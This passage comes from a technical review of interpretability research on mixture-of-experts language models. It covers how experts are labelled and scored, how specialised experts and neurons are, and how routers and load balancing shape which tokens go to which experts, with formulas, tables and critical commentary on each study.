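Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. Qwen3-30B-A3B had the highest average, with many scores above 0.9. Herbst and colleagues link this to its sparser routing, but three models are weak evidence for a trend.

The labels fall into a few types, which roughly follow depth:

- **Morphological** experts, mostly in early layers, put split words back together. One in OLMoE's layer 1 responds to "amine" in "glutamine" and promotes pieces of other rare chemical terms.
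- **Syntactic** experts continue grammatical structures. One in ERNIE's layer 15 responds to words such as "and" and "or" and promotes likely continuations.
- **Semantic** experts come closest to the old idea of a domain expert. One in OLMoE's layer 4 works mostly on patents and legal documents.
- **Operational** experts enforce formatting. One in OLMoE's layer 15 closes brackets in LaTeX.

A few experts seem narrower still. One in Qwen3's layer 44 responds to Iranian provinces, counties and districts, and one in OLMoE's layer 14 responds to the rules of role-playing games. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are fine-grained task specialists. On their account, an expert may be active only in LaTeX, but it closes brackets there rather than handling LaTeX as a whole.

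They also examined five labels that scored badly, and most were too narrow. One label described verbs of achievement and overcoming, because words like "defeat" and "prevail" stood out in the examples, but the expert also handled ordinary verbs such as "pull", "do" and "call". Every example the scorer accepted under that label was correct, but the scorer found only a tenth of the expert's examples.

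A good score doesn't guarantee a correct description either. The label "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African" scored 0.88 for one expert in OLMoE's layer 9. On closer inspection, Herbst and colleagues concluded that the expert detects letter patterns such as "iy", "az" and "awa" and promotes fragments that look similar. Such patterns are common in transliterated names, so the label scored well despite misdescribing what the expert does.

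### How specialised is an expert?

As a check that doesn't rely on labels, Herbst and colleagues measured how far each expert departs from the average of its layer. They sorted the vocabulary into k clusters of similar tokens, with k ranging from 10 to 5,000. At k = 10 a cluster is very broad (one consists of word stems), while at k = 5,000 one contains "bee", "bees" and "Honey". If P(c) is the share of an expert's tokens in cluster c, and Q(c) is the average share over all experts in the layer, the specialisation score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

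S = ½ Σ P(c) log₂(P(c)/M(c)) + ½ Σ Q(c) log₂(Q(c)/M(c))

where M(c) is the average of P(c) and Q(c), and both sums run over the clusters. An expert identical to the layer average scores 0, and one with no overlap at all scores 1. To correct for small samples, Herbst and colleagues subtract the score that an expert would get by drawing the same number of tokens at random. They compute the score once for the tokens that the expert receives and once for the tokens that it promotes.

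| OLMoE expert | Label F1 | Received, k = 10 | Received, k = 5,000 | Promoted, k = 10 | Promoted, k = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, LaTeX brackets | 1.00 | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Layer 14, role-playing games | 0.82 | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Layer 9, "non-Western" names | 0.88 | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

In OLMoE's late layers, the scores for promoted tokens rise steeply and are far higher at k = 5,000 than at k = 10. Herbst and colleagues take this as strong evidence that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks rather than broad domains.

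Part of the rise comes from the measure itself. Merging clusters can never increase the divergence, so finer clusters will nearly always give a higher score, whatever the experts do. The informative part is the size of the difference between the coarse and fine scores. Suppose a vocabulary has two broad topics with two subtopics each, and all four subtopics are equally common in the layer. Three imaginary experts would score as follows.

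| The expert promotes | Coarse score (2 topics) | Fine score (4 subtopics) |
|---|---|---|
| One whole topic | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| One subtopic | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| One subtopic from each topic | 0 | 0.31 |

An expert for a whole topic scores no higher with the finer clusters, so the OLMoE results are evidence against broad domain experts. But an expert with two unrelated jobs, like the last one in the table, can have a coarse score near zero and a much higher fine score. An expert with one narrow job could have the same scores if its tokens belonged to a broad cluster that is already common throughout the layer, as may be true of brackets. The measure can't distinguish between one narrow job and two unrelated ones in these cases.

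### Many unrelated jobs

Lasy and colleagues argue that most experts have several unrelated jobs. They reason that a layer has far fewer experts than text has micro-domains, their term for narrow subjects, constructions and patterns of reasoning, so many micro-domains have to share an expert. Under the *domain specialisation hypothesis*, similar micro-domains share an expert, so anatomy, diseases and medical procedures would all go to a medical expert. Under the *superposed specialisation hypothesis*, the micro-domains that share an expert are mostly unrelated.

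They expect the second arrangement mainly because features that are seldom active together can share space with little interference, which is also the reasoning behind superposition. An expert that handles both bruises and diodes will rarely encounter both at once, so it can use the same weights for each. Load balancing may also lead to this arrangement.

To test the two hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features as stand-ins for micro-domains. For each expert they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. A language model described each feature, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 groups. The features of a coherent domain expert should all fall into one group. They fell into 10.8 groups on average in layer 15 of OLMoE, and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. Twenty features scattered at random over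 50 equal groups would occupy

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

of them. Real experts are therefore far from having one topic, though their features are more closely related than a random selection. The figure for chance would be lower if the groups were unequal in size, which would put real experts closer to random.

The design of the test favours a high count. Lasy and colleagues assigned each feature to at most one expert, so experts that share a topic must divide its features between them. The count also gives a minor feature the same weight as a dominant one. A more serious problem is that the test groups features by subject, and one task can apply to many subjects. An expert that continues any phrase after "and" might draw on features for law, cookery and programming, and would look scattered even though it always does the same thing. Lasy and colleagues suggest that experts may group inputs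 by the processing they need rather than by their meaning, and they call for tests of that idea.

### Predicting when the router will choose an expert

The same paper turns the hypothesis into a method for describing experts, also called RouterInterp. It first measures how close an expert comes to selection on a given token. If sᵢ is the router's score for expert i, and τᵢ is the k-th highest score among the other experts, the margin is

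mᵢ = sᵢ − τᵢ

and the router selects the expert when the margin is positive. In the invented layer, where the scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1 and two experts run, expert 2 has a margin of 1 and expert 3 has a margin of −1. RouterInterp then estimates how much each SAE feature adds to the margin, by multiplying the feature's strength by the rate at which the margin rises along the feature's direction. It keeps the 45 features that add most when the router selects the expert, compared with when it doesn't.

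For each of these features, a language model (Claude Sonnet 5) reads passages in which the feature is active, including some where the router chose the expert and some where it did not. The model then combines its findings into one description of the expert, which may list several unrelated uses. For example, the description of one expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b covers bruises and other injuries, code and technical notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components.

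A second model then uses the description to judge 100 new passages, including 15 in which the router chose the expert at least once and 85 in which it never did. Lasy and colleagues tested several kinds of description this way, including labels made by the method of Herbst and colleagues.

| Basis for the prediction | OLMoE, mean F1 | gpt-oss-20b, mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.60 | 0.49 |
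| Labels from the expert's strongest outputs | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| The 100 tokens most often routed to the expert | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

RouterInterp did best in every layer tested. On gpt-oss-20b, it also beat descriptions that a language model wrote without SAE features, using only passages in which the expert was active. Those descriptions scored 0.42 on average. This suggests that RouterInterp's advantage comes at least partly from the SAE features. In a small check on 150 examples, the scoring model agreed with human judges 86% of the time, and the judges agreed with each other 81% of the time.

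Still, 0.49 and 0.60 are modest scores. In one of the gpt-oss-20b versions, about 47% of the passages the scorer accepted were correct, and it found 64% of the passages it should have. The description would give a person a useful but unreliable idea of when the expert runs.

### Why the same labels score 0.8 and 0.3

On OLMoE, labels made with Herbst and colleagues' method mostly scored above 0.8 in their own test but averaged 0.31 in this one. Some of the drop comes from the mix of examples, because F1 depends on the share that are positive. Suppose a scorer using a label correctly accepts 80% of the positive examples, which are those from the expert, and wrongly accepts 20% of the negative ones. With 10 positives and 10 negatives, the scorer makes 8 correct detections, 2 false alarms and 2 misses, for an F1 of 0.80. With 15 positives and 85 negatives, it makes 12 correct detections, 17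 false alarms and 3 misses, for an F1 of 0.55.

That still leaves a drop from 0.55 to 0.31. Lasy and colleagues used a stricter scorer, which rejects matches based only on a shared word, but the choice of examples is probably at least as important. Two million tokens make 62,500 sequences of 32 tokens, and each expert's label comes from its top 40, fewer than one in a thousand. The positive test examples come from the same 40, and the negative ones show other experts' strongest outputs. The labels therefore describe an expert's strongest outputs and are tested only on strong outputs, whereas RouterInterp has to predict every time the router chooses the expert, whether its output is large or small.

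With an even load, an OLMoE expert would receive about 250,000 of the two million tokens, or an eighth. LaTeX brackets and text about role-playing games each make up less than an eighth of the Pile, so the experts with those labels would also receive other text. The bracket-closing label has a perfect score, but the router sends that expert all kinds of tokens, in nearly the same proportions as the rest of the layer. The role-playing games expert mostly receives common words such as "and", "of" and "into". Even if these experts had a tenth of the normal load, much of the text they process would probably fall outside their labels.

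Herbst and colleagues can reasonably respond that an expert hardly matters on tokens where it adds only a short vector. This defence is weaker if much of the expert's total output comes from such tokens, since many small contributions can add up. Their trigger-target test of the labels, covered in a later section, also used prompts written to fit the label.

The two findings are compatible, because an expert can have one prominent job when its output is strongest and a mixture of others the rest of the time. For example, "closes LaTeX brackets" may describe this expert's strongest outputs well but be a poor guide to when it runs. Knowing when it runs matters more to someone planning to remove or alter the expert, because the change will affect every token that passes through it.

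Lasy and colleagues apply similar reasoning to other reports of specialised experts. Researchers have found experts that run most often on a particular language, and small sets of experts whose removal stops a model from refusing requests. These results show that an expert takes part in a behaviour, but not that this is all it does.

### Specialised neurons in mixed experts

If most experts are mixed, the specialised parts may be smaller than an expert. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for them among individual neurons in six MoE models. Their measure, Routing-Aware Magnitude Profiling (RAMP), gives each neuron an importance score for a body of text:

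I = √( Σₜ [g(t) · a(t)]² ) · ‖w‖

Here a(t) is the neuron's activation on token t, g(t) is the router's weight for the neuron's expert, and w is the vector that the neuron writes to the residual stream when its activation is 1. A neuron scores highly if it contributes a lot to the expert's weighted output, and scores zero for tokens on which its expert doesn't run.

The researchers collected nine groups of documents covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. Each subject except code had one group of free-form text and one of multiple-choice questions. They split each group in half and, in every layer, selected the 6.25% of neurons with the highest scores on each half. Two halves of the same group shared 58–74% of these neurons, depending on the model, while different groups shared 15–24% and random sets would be expected to share about 6%. The pattern was the same when they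 selected anywhere from 1% to 12.5% of neurons.

These sets partly reflect the format of the text. Within a subject, free-form and multiple-choice text shared only 35% of their neurons on average across the four selection sizes. The two halves of a group also come from the same datasets, so some of their 58–74% overlap may reflect the style of those datasets. Subject still seems to matter, because the two medical groups overlapped more than any other pair in five of the six models, at 41–52%.

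Experts still matter on this account, because the important neurons for a given group are concentrated in relatively few of them. In OLMoE, 7 of the 64 experts in a layer held 64% of the selected neurons on average. Zhou and colleagues estimated how much overlap would remain if each expert supplied the same number of neurons, but chosen at random within that expert. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they estimated 38%, compared with a real overlap of 66%. Knowing which experts are involved therefore raises the expected overlap from 6% to 38%, and knowing which neurons inside them raises it by another 28 points. The experts account for much less in Qwen1.5-MoE, an older model, where the corresponding figures are 18% and 58%.

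Some neurons were selected for only one of the nine groups. For each group, 13–23% of experts held more than their share of these neurons, and together those experts held 66–83% of them. The router tended to send an expert more of the text that its neurons favoured, with median correlations of 0.37 to 0.67. This offers a way to settle the 2024 dispute. Experts can have real domain preferences because they contain more neurons for some domains than for others, but a layer can still lack clear domain experts because nearly every expert contains neurons for several domains.

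RAMP measures how large a neuron's contribution is, not what the contribution does. It also includes the router's weight, so part of its correlation with routing is automatic. When Zhou and colleagues divided each score by the number of tokens the expert received, the median correlations were still positive but weak, between 0.16 and 0.38.

Neuron sets also change in ways that expert-level statistics don't show. Zhou and colleagues compared importance rankings across successive checkpoints of OLMoE's training. From one checkpoint to the next, the median correlation was 0.99 for the rankings of whole experts and 0.94 for those of neurons. The small changes in the neuron rankings accumulated, and the correlation between the first and last checkpoints was only 0.34. An expert could therefore keep the same importance in its layer while different neurons inside it became important, and a description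 of the expert from an early checkpoint might no longer apply.

### Experts that serve every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, report what looks like the opposite of specialisation, a "standing committee" of experts that rank highly in most domains. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains such as mathematics, law and biomedicine. For each domain, they averaged the router's weights and ranked the experts in each layer. They kept the experts that were near the top in more than 80% of domains, then chose those with the best combination of high average rank and steady rank across domains.

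All three models tested had such committees, usually of one to four experts per layer. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. OLMoE's committees received less, between 15% and 44%. DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two shared experts, which evidently don't prevent committees from forming. In a qualitative comparison, committee members handled words such as "which", "suppose" and "the", while a changing set of other experts handled technical terms.

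However, Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice questions are likely to end in much the same way in law as in chemistry, and routing depends heavily on the token, so similar routing there is weak evidence about routing in the rest of the text. An expert could dominate at this position and still have an ordinary load overall, which would make it a specialist in the ends of questions rather than a generalist.

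A second test used web text in ten languages, sorted into four groups. Small committees appeared again in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but in the 14 layers with results for both tests, only 8 of the 32 experts on the MMLU committees were also on the web-text committees. That is more than the one or so expected by chance, so a few experts may be general-purpose. For most, committee membership seems to depend on the kind of text.

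The neuron study is also evidence against the idea that the same committee of experts handles every subject. Zhou and colleagues calculated the maximum possible overlap between the neuron sets of two document groups, given how many neurons each set takes from each expert. This maximum would be 100% if every group relied on the same experts to the same degree. It was between 22% and 54%, depending on the model and how many neurons were selected, so different kinds of text draw on noticeably different experts.

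Committee members do matter to the model. When Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the share of correct MMLU answers fell from 39% to 12% for a shallow layer and to 3% for a deep one. They acknowledge that they didn't compare this with suppressing other experts, so the drop might partly reflect the effect of removing any heavily weighted component. In the deep layer, the intervention also seems to have disrupted the way the model answers rather than removed knowledge. The model still answered 62% of the questions but got only about one in twenty of those right, while guessing among the four options would get one in four.

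### How much work do experts save?

Experts are appealing partly because there are far fewer of them than SAE features. The SAEs that Lasy and colleagues trained for OLMoE have 32,768 features per layer, and the public ones they used for gpt-oss-20b have 131,072. The table shows the totals if every layer had an SAE of that size. Qwen3-30B-A3B has a residual stream as wide as OLMoE's, so its row assumes the same SAE size.

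| Model | Experts | SAE features over all layers | Features per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 1,024 | 524,288 | 512 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 1,572,864 | 256 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 768 | 3,145,728 | 4,096 |

A person who spent a minute on each label could read one for every expert in OLMoE in about 17 hours. At the same rate, reading a description of every SAE feature would take more than four years of full-time work. The costs of automatic labelling differ by the same ratio if each label takes a similar amount of text.

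The comparison is too favorable to experts, because one label per expert seems to be too few. If each OLMoE expert needed eleven descriptions, one for each group of features that Lasy and colleagues found, the total would be about 11,000. The number of SAE features is still nearly fifty times larger. But eleven is probably an underestimate, since it comes from only the 20 most predictive features of each expert. SAE features also describe the whole residual stream, including what attention adds to it, while expert labels cover only the routed feed-forward layers. Lasy and colleagues suggest that combinations of experts, or expert paths through several layers, might be easier to interpret than single experts, but there are vastly more combinations and paths than experts.

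Training the SAEs doesn't take long for a small model. The four for OLMoE took about two hours in total on a single A100 graphics processor, so a set for all 16 layers might take eight. The largest models would require much more compute.

RouterInterp avoids only some of this work. It uses 45 features per expert, or 46,080 for all of OLMoE, which is about 9% of the full dictionary. Finding those features still requires training an SAE for each layer, and a poor SAE makes the descriptions worse. Labelling experts from their strongest outputs needs no SAE, but on OLMoE those labels predicted routing slightly worse than a list of common tokens did.

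## What decides which expert a token visits?

Written descriptions of experts predict the router's choices only moderately well. The descriptions may be poor, or the router's categories may not match anything a person would name, since training rewards only prediction and an even load across experts. On the second view, routing is a heuristic that the network learns early in training and keeps because it works well enough.

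### What the router learns from

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, point out how little information training gives a router about the experts it passes over. If C is the prediction loss, y is the layer's output and the weights gⱼ of the selected experts sum to one, the gradient for the score of an expert that ran is

∂C/∂sⱼ = gⱼ ∇C · (Eⱼ(x) − y)

where ∇C is the gradient of the loss with respect to y. Training therefore raises an expert's score if moving the output towards Eⱼ(x) would lower the loss. For an expert that did not run, this gradient is zero, so nothing in training reveals whether it would have done better. Load balancing doesn't fill the gap, because it depends on how often the router picks each expert and not on what the experts output.

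Yoon and colleagues tested the router's choices on correct solutions to hard mathematics problems, changing the routing in the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B one token at a time. They compared the router's eight experts with 32 other sets of eight, drawn with some randomness from the experts it scored highest. On about 79% of tokens the choice hardly mattered, since nearly every set gave the correct next token a very high probability. On the hardest 7%, the router's set was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% for a set picked at random. The best set gave the correct token an average probability of 60.6%, compared with 40.2% for the router's set.

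These figures suggest that on hard tokens the router's choice is about as good as a typical alternative, so its usefulness for prediction doesn't explain why the router made it. They don't show that the router does worse than chance. The alternatives are random variations on the router's own ranking, so its choice probably lies near the middle of them and is rarely the best of the 33. Picking the best set also requires the correct next token, which no router has. When Yoon and colleagues retrained the last router on such comparisons, the model's results on competition problems improved only slightly, and the gap on hard tokens stayed at about 20 percentage points.

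### Similar hidden states get similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, trace routing to a simpler cause. A router multiplies the hidden state h, the normalised residual-stream vector that enters the layer, by a matrix R with one row per expert. Because this map is linear, tokens with similar hidden states get similar scores. Their Proposition 1 says that for any two tokens i and j,

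‖Rhᵢ − Rhⱼ‖ ≤ ‖RΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖R(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' scores. Π keeps only the main directions of the hidden states (their top singular vectors), so Π(hᵢ − hⱼ) is the difference between the two tokens' hidden states along those directions. ‖RΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can magnify this difference. The last term covers the remaining directions and is small if the two hidden states differ little along them.

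Two tokens that are close along the main directions must get nearly the same scores. Tokens with similar scores need not be close, because the inequality sets only an upper limit on the difference in scores. A router that turns 2,048 numbers into 64 scores discards many differences between hidden states, so tokens with very different states may still share experts.

The researchers checked this in the middle layer of five models, comparing every pair of tokens in 16 passages of web text. Pairs with close hidden states always had close scores, while pairs with distant hidden states had either close or distant scores. The researchers found a similar result when they compared whole documents, 100 from the web and 100 about mathematics. Documents from different collections also had less similar hidden states, which would explain why experts appear to prefer certain domains.

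The proposition limits how far the scores can move, but a small movement can still change which experts run. In the invented layer from the first section, expert 2's score is x₁ and expert 3's is x₂ − 2x₁. A token with x = (1, 2.9) gives them scores of 1 and 0.9, and goes to experts 1 and 2. A token with x = (1, 3.1) gives them scores of 1 and 1.1, and goes to experts 1 and 3. Real routers are also sensitive to small changes. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only the top 1,200 of 2,048 directions, the highest-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. They describe similarity of hidden states as necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use. This is too strong on both counts, because different states can share experts, and similar states can go to different experts when scores are nearly tied.

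Hidden states depend on both the token and its context, and context matters more in deeper layers. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to much the same experts in an everyday sentence as in a programming context, but the overlap shrank in later layers. The OpenMoE paper had reported that routing ignores context, a finding that Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick attribute to insufficient training.

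Proposition 1 holds for any linear router, even a random one, so it doesn't show whether the categories mean anything. If medical texts have similar hidden states, they will go to similar experts, and those experts will look like medical specialists. The question then becomes why the hidden states are arranged as they are, which is an open problem for dense models too. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick conclude that explaining specialisation is at least as hard as explaining that arrangement. This may be too pessimistic, since explaining routing requires explaining only the part of the hidden state that the router uses.

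### How load balancing shapes the categories

Load balancing affects which similarities the router responds to. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick write each hidden state in a batch as hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where μ is what all the tokens have in common and the differences ξᵢ average to zero. They use a simplified balancing loss, the squared distance between the batch's average softmax output and a perfectly even split. If the scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear, so the differences cancel out in the average and only the effect of μ remains. The loss is then near its minimum only if

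Rμ ≈ c · (1, 1, …, 1)

So μ adds the same amount c to every expert's score and doesn't change their ranking. Balancing trains the router to ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common (Proposition 2).

Whether that harms specialisation depends on what is in the batch. Suppose a hypothetical layer has two experts and sends each token to one of them. The first number in a token's hidden state is 1 for code and −1 for law, and the second is 1 for a word and −1 for punctuation. A router with vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) sorts tokens by topic, while one with vectors (0, 1) and (0, −1) sorts them by token type.

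Suppose a batch consists entirely of code, half words and half punctuation. Then μ = (1, 0), which reflects the tokens' shared topic. The topic router gives every token the scores 1 and −1, which the softmax turns into 0.88 and 0.12, and it sends the whole batch to expert 1. Without the constant α, its balancing loss, as defined in the first section, is 2 × (1 × 0.88 + 0 × 0.12) = 1.76. The token-type router splits the batch evenly, so its loss is 1.

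| Router sorts by | Code batch | Law batch | Both batches pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 1.76 | 1.76 | 1.00 |
| Token type | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Balancing each batch separately penalises the topic router on both batches, so training pushes it to send tokens of the same topic to different experts. Pooling the batches makes μ zero and removes the penalty.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Demons in the Detail* that real training often resembles the separate batches. Developers split each training batch into micro-batches and spread them over many chips. Common software calculates the balancing loss within each micro-batch, which may contain only a few sequences, often from one domain. Qiu and colleagues instead had the chips share their counts of how many tokens went to each expert, so the loss applied to the whole batch.

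The change improved prediction in models of three sizes, from 3.4 to 43 billion total parameters. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, fell from 8.17 to 8.04 in the smallest model and from 5.78 to 5.60 in a 15-billion-parameter model. Balancing over random samples from the whole batch, each the size of a micro-batch, also gave a perplexity of 8.04 in the smallest model, so the gain came from the variety of tokens rather than their number. Weakening the balancing loss within micro-batches helped only slightly.

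Experts also showed clearer preferences for domains under whole-batch balancing. Many experts had selection frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics, while with micro-batch balancing none exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics. Three kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most frequently selected experts, and few of these were among the experts selected most often for code. Qiu and colleagues measured only how often the router selected each expert, so the results show that it favors different experts for different domains, but not what those experts do.

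They suggest that micro-batch balancing partly explains why studies of models such as Mixtral found little specialisation by topic. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick give a different reason for Mixtral, that its developers probably made the experts by copying the layers of a dense model. Both explanations are compatible with the one in the previous section, that each Mixtral expert processes too large a share of the text to have a narrow topic.

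The connection to Proposition 2 is plausible but unproven. The proposition considers only balancing, whereas real routers also learn from the prediction loss, and the paper that states it offers it only as a possible explanation of what Qiu and colleagues found. That paper does report that the router in gpt-oss-20b, which had a balancing loss, suppresses the direction that its hidden states share, while two models without such a loss show no sign of this. But both of those models also used a different optimiser, Muon. Hidden states become more alike with depth in gpt-oss-20b but not in one of those two models, so that model's router may have had less to suppress.

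Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, studied balancing on text with known categories. They used Wikipedia articles in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic, and gave their models 32 experts with four active, so that each language could have four of its own. They measured specialisation by routing purity, which is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over the experts. It is 1 if every expert processes only one language and ⅛ if every expert processes all eight equally. It excludes tokens, such as digits and punctuation, that belong to no particular language.

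The researchers trained 98 small models, each with one MoE layer. When training balanced expert use within a single sequence, models could gain purity only by using their experts less evenly. When it balanced use across more sequences, both purity and evenness could increase. The choice among the four balancing methods made much less difference than the amount of text they covered. Limiting the number of tokens per expert and dropping the excess also prevented specialisation.

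Falke and colleagues found that, in models with 9.6 billion total parameters, balancing the load over 64 sequences gave a lower loss than balancing it over four, especially on mathematics and scientific papers. This agrees with the results from the small models, although at the larger size the researchers inferred specialisation from the loss. Recent models still have some pressure to balance the load within single sequences. DeepSeek's V4 models rely mainly on a bias for each expert, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also describes a slight balancing loss within each sequence.

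### Routing that a reader would not expect

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick describe three cases in which texts about the same thing use different experts, or unrelated texts use the same ones. These cases suggest that hidden states don't reflect meaning as a person would understand it.

One experiment took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions and ran the texts through three MoE models. Each solution was represented by the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of its tokens. The overlap between two solutions was the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. Solutions to the same question by different models overlapped by about 60%, no more than solutions to different questions by the same model. Two solutions to the same question by the same model overlapped more.

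So the way a solution is written seems to affect routing about as much as the question does. This is weaker evidence against topic specialists than it may seem, because every text compared is a solution to a mathematics problem, and an expert in algebra could appear in all the sets. The 60% figure is hard to interpret without the sizes of the sets, since two random sets that each contain three quarters of the experts would also overlap by 60%.

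The experts used on a prompt also did not reliably predict those used on the answer. The researchers compared expert use in a model called Ling-mini on three pairs of prompts, such as requests to explain the same concept in plain and in mathematical language. The two prompts in each pair used nearly identical experts, but once the model began to answer, expert use stayed similar in some pairs and diverged sharply in others. Three pairs are too few to show how common this is, but labels based only on prompts could miss much of what experts do during generation.

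In the deep layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage on the history of Wimbledon used almost exactly the same experts while the model was reading its input. The researchers then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing them by their use on a single handwritten paragraph. The loss on prompts about four different topics rose by less than 10%. It rose much more on text that included the model's answers, so the removed experts mattered once generation began.

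This is probably because late layers prepare the output. Answers from gpt-oss-20b begin with the same formatting tokens whatever the question, so the late hidden states for different prompts may become similar. Removing the chat formatting reduced the effect, and ERNIE-4.5, which doesn't produce this kind of structured reasoning, showed no comparable collapse. The "standing committees" in the previous section may have a similar cause, if the same experts prepare a standard form of answer at the end of every exam question.

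### Does it matter where the tokens go?

The experts' categories would reveal something about language if a model could predict well with only one way of dividing up tokens, but they are partly accidents of training if many divisions work equally well. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) tested this in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* by changing the routing rule in small models with 76 to 84 million parameters. Each layer had 1,024 experts of one neuron each, and usually 12 ran for each token.

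Most of the models used a cosine router, which reduces the hidden state to 64 numbers and picks the experts whose learned vectors point in the most similar directions. The best of the five main versions reached a perplexity of 33.93. Freezing random expert vectors raised this to 35.03, and replacing the router with hash routing, a fixed rule based on position, raised it to 36.04. An ordinary linear router reached 32.76 with about five times as many routing parameters, and a cosine router of that size reached 33.14.

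Their main statistical result is that the five versions of the cosine router were equivalent to within one point of perplexity. The five differ mainly in how and how often a token chooses experts within a layer, so their equivalence provides little evidence about categories. The frozen and hash-routed models are more relevant, but the researchers trained each only once.

They read the small differences as evidence that routing hardly affects quality. But a dense model with 12 neurons per layer, and so the same computation per token, reached a perplexity of 34.49. The best of the five cosine routers improved on that by only about half a point, despite having 1,024 experts to choose from, and even the linear router improved on it by less than two points. The frozen and hash-routed models did worse than the dense model. Removing the experts' output raised perplexity from 33.9 to 494.5, so the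 trained model depends heavily on these layers. But because choosing between experts helped so little, the experiment can't show much about how to choose them.

In *Self-Routing*, Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026) report a test in which routing matters more. They trained models based on GPT-2 with eight experts per layer, two of them active. Their self-routing model has no router and instead uses the last eight numbers of the hidden state as the experts' scores. They compared it with models that used a learned router, a frozen random router, or new random scores each time the model ran. The perplexities of the two studies are comparable only within a column.

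| Routing rule | Uses the hidden state? | Ternovtsii and Bilak | Mohamud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear router | Yes | 32.76 | 26.7 |
| Learned cosine router | Yes | 33.93 | – |
| Frozen random router | Yes | 35.03 | 27.0 |
| Self-routing | Yes | – | 27.4 |
| Fixed hash | No | 36.04 | – |
| New random scores each time | No | – | 34.6 |
| Dense model | – | 34.49 | 33.6 |

The frozen router kept about 96% of the learned router's advantage over new random scores, so "random routing" can mean two very different things. A frozen random router sends similar hidden states to similar experts, as Proposition 1 requires, and does so throughout training. Each expert therefore gets a consistent kind of input to adapt to. With new random scores, every expert gets a random sample of all text, and the same token may go to different experts each time. The model with new random scores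 did worse than the dense one, even though it used twice as much feed-forward computation per token.

Even when the router is frozen, the rest of the network can still learn to adjust its hidden states, so the division of tokens isn't arbitrary. Mohamud and colleagues found evidence of this in the self-routing model, where part of the hidden state serves as the expert scores. Tokens formed clearer groups by expert in that part than in other parts of the hidden state. This complicates the claim by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick that specialisation comes from the hidden states rather than the routing, since the hidden states adapt to the routing rule.

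Most of these comparisons also left out load balancing, and that may have hurt the learned router's results. In a later test with a LLaMA-based model, self-routing was slightly ahead without balancing, but adding a balancing loss gave the learned router a slightly lower loss, 2.821 compared with 2.833 for self-routing.

Even if many ways of dividing tokens among experts are adequate, a better one may exist. In the multilingual testbed, Falke and colleagues built a reference router that sent tokens to experts reserved for their language. When they applied this rule to the half of the tokens most clearly tied to one language and let the router learn the rest, the model did better than with any fully learned router they tested. When they applied it to all tokens, the model did worse than with learned routing. Human categories can therefore improve routing, but only for tokens they fit, and the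 testbed's eight scripts make this an unusually easy case.

They also trained the same 98 configurations on an ordinary mixture of text, and the differences in routing that had appeared in the testbed did not show up in the loss. Similar perplexities in small models, such as those the other two studies found, are therefore weak evidence that routing won't matter in large models.

Together, the experiments suggest that a model can predict well with different divisions of tokens among its experts, but predicts better when the division is consistent and depends on content. Once a division is in place, experts adapt to it. In the self-routing model, one expert received many punctuation and whitespace tokens, while others received mostly words or word continuations. Divisions also seem to settle early. Qiu and colleagues switched a model to whole-batch balancing after a tenth of its training,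 and it still ended up performing worse than one that had used it from the start.

If the division is partly accidental, a second training run could produce different experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak compared two runs by listing the 20 words that each expert promotes most and finding its closest match in the other run. The lists overlapped by about 0.15 on average, or roughly five shared words. That is roughly five times the chance level, since the best of 1,024 random matches would overlap by about 0.03. Ternovtsii and Bilak report about 500 times chance because they use the expected overlap of a single random pair of lists. Some roles recur between runs, but a label for an expert in one model shouldn't be expected to carry over to another.

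When tokens are divided among experts by accident, the experts may or may not take on distinct functions. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that the first few layers of DeepSeek's V4 models choose experts using a hash of the token's identity. Anyone who knows the hash can list which tokens each expert in those layers will process. The tokens on a list need not have a common theme, and the experts might all do the same kind of work on different parts of the vocabulary.

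## Can an expert be understood apart from the residual stream and attention?

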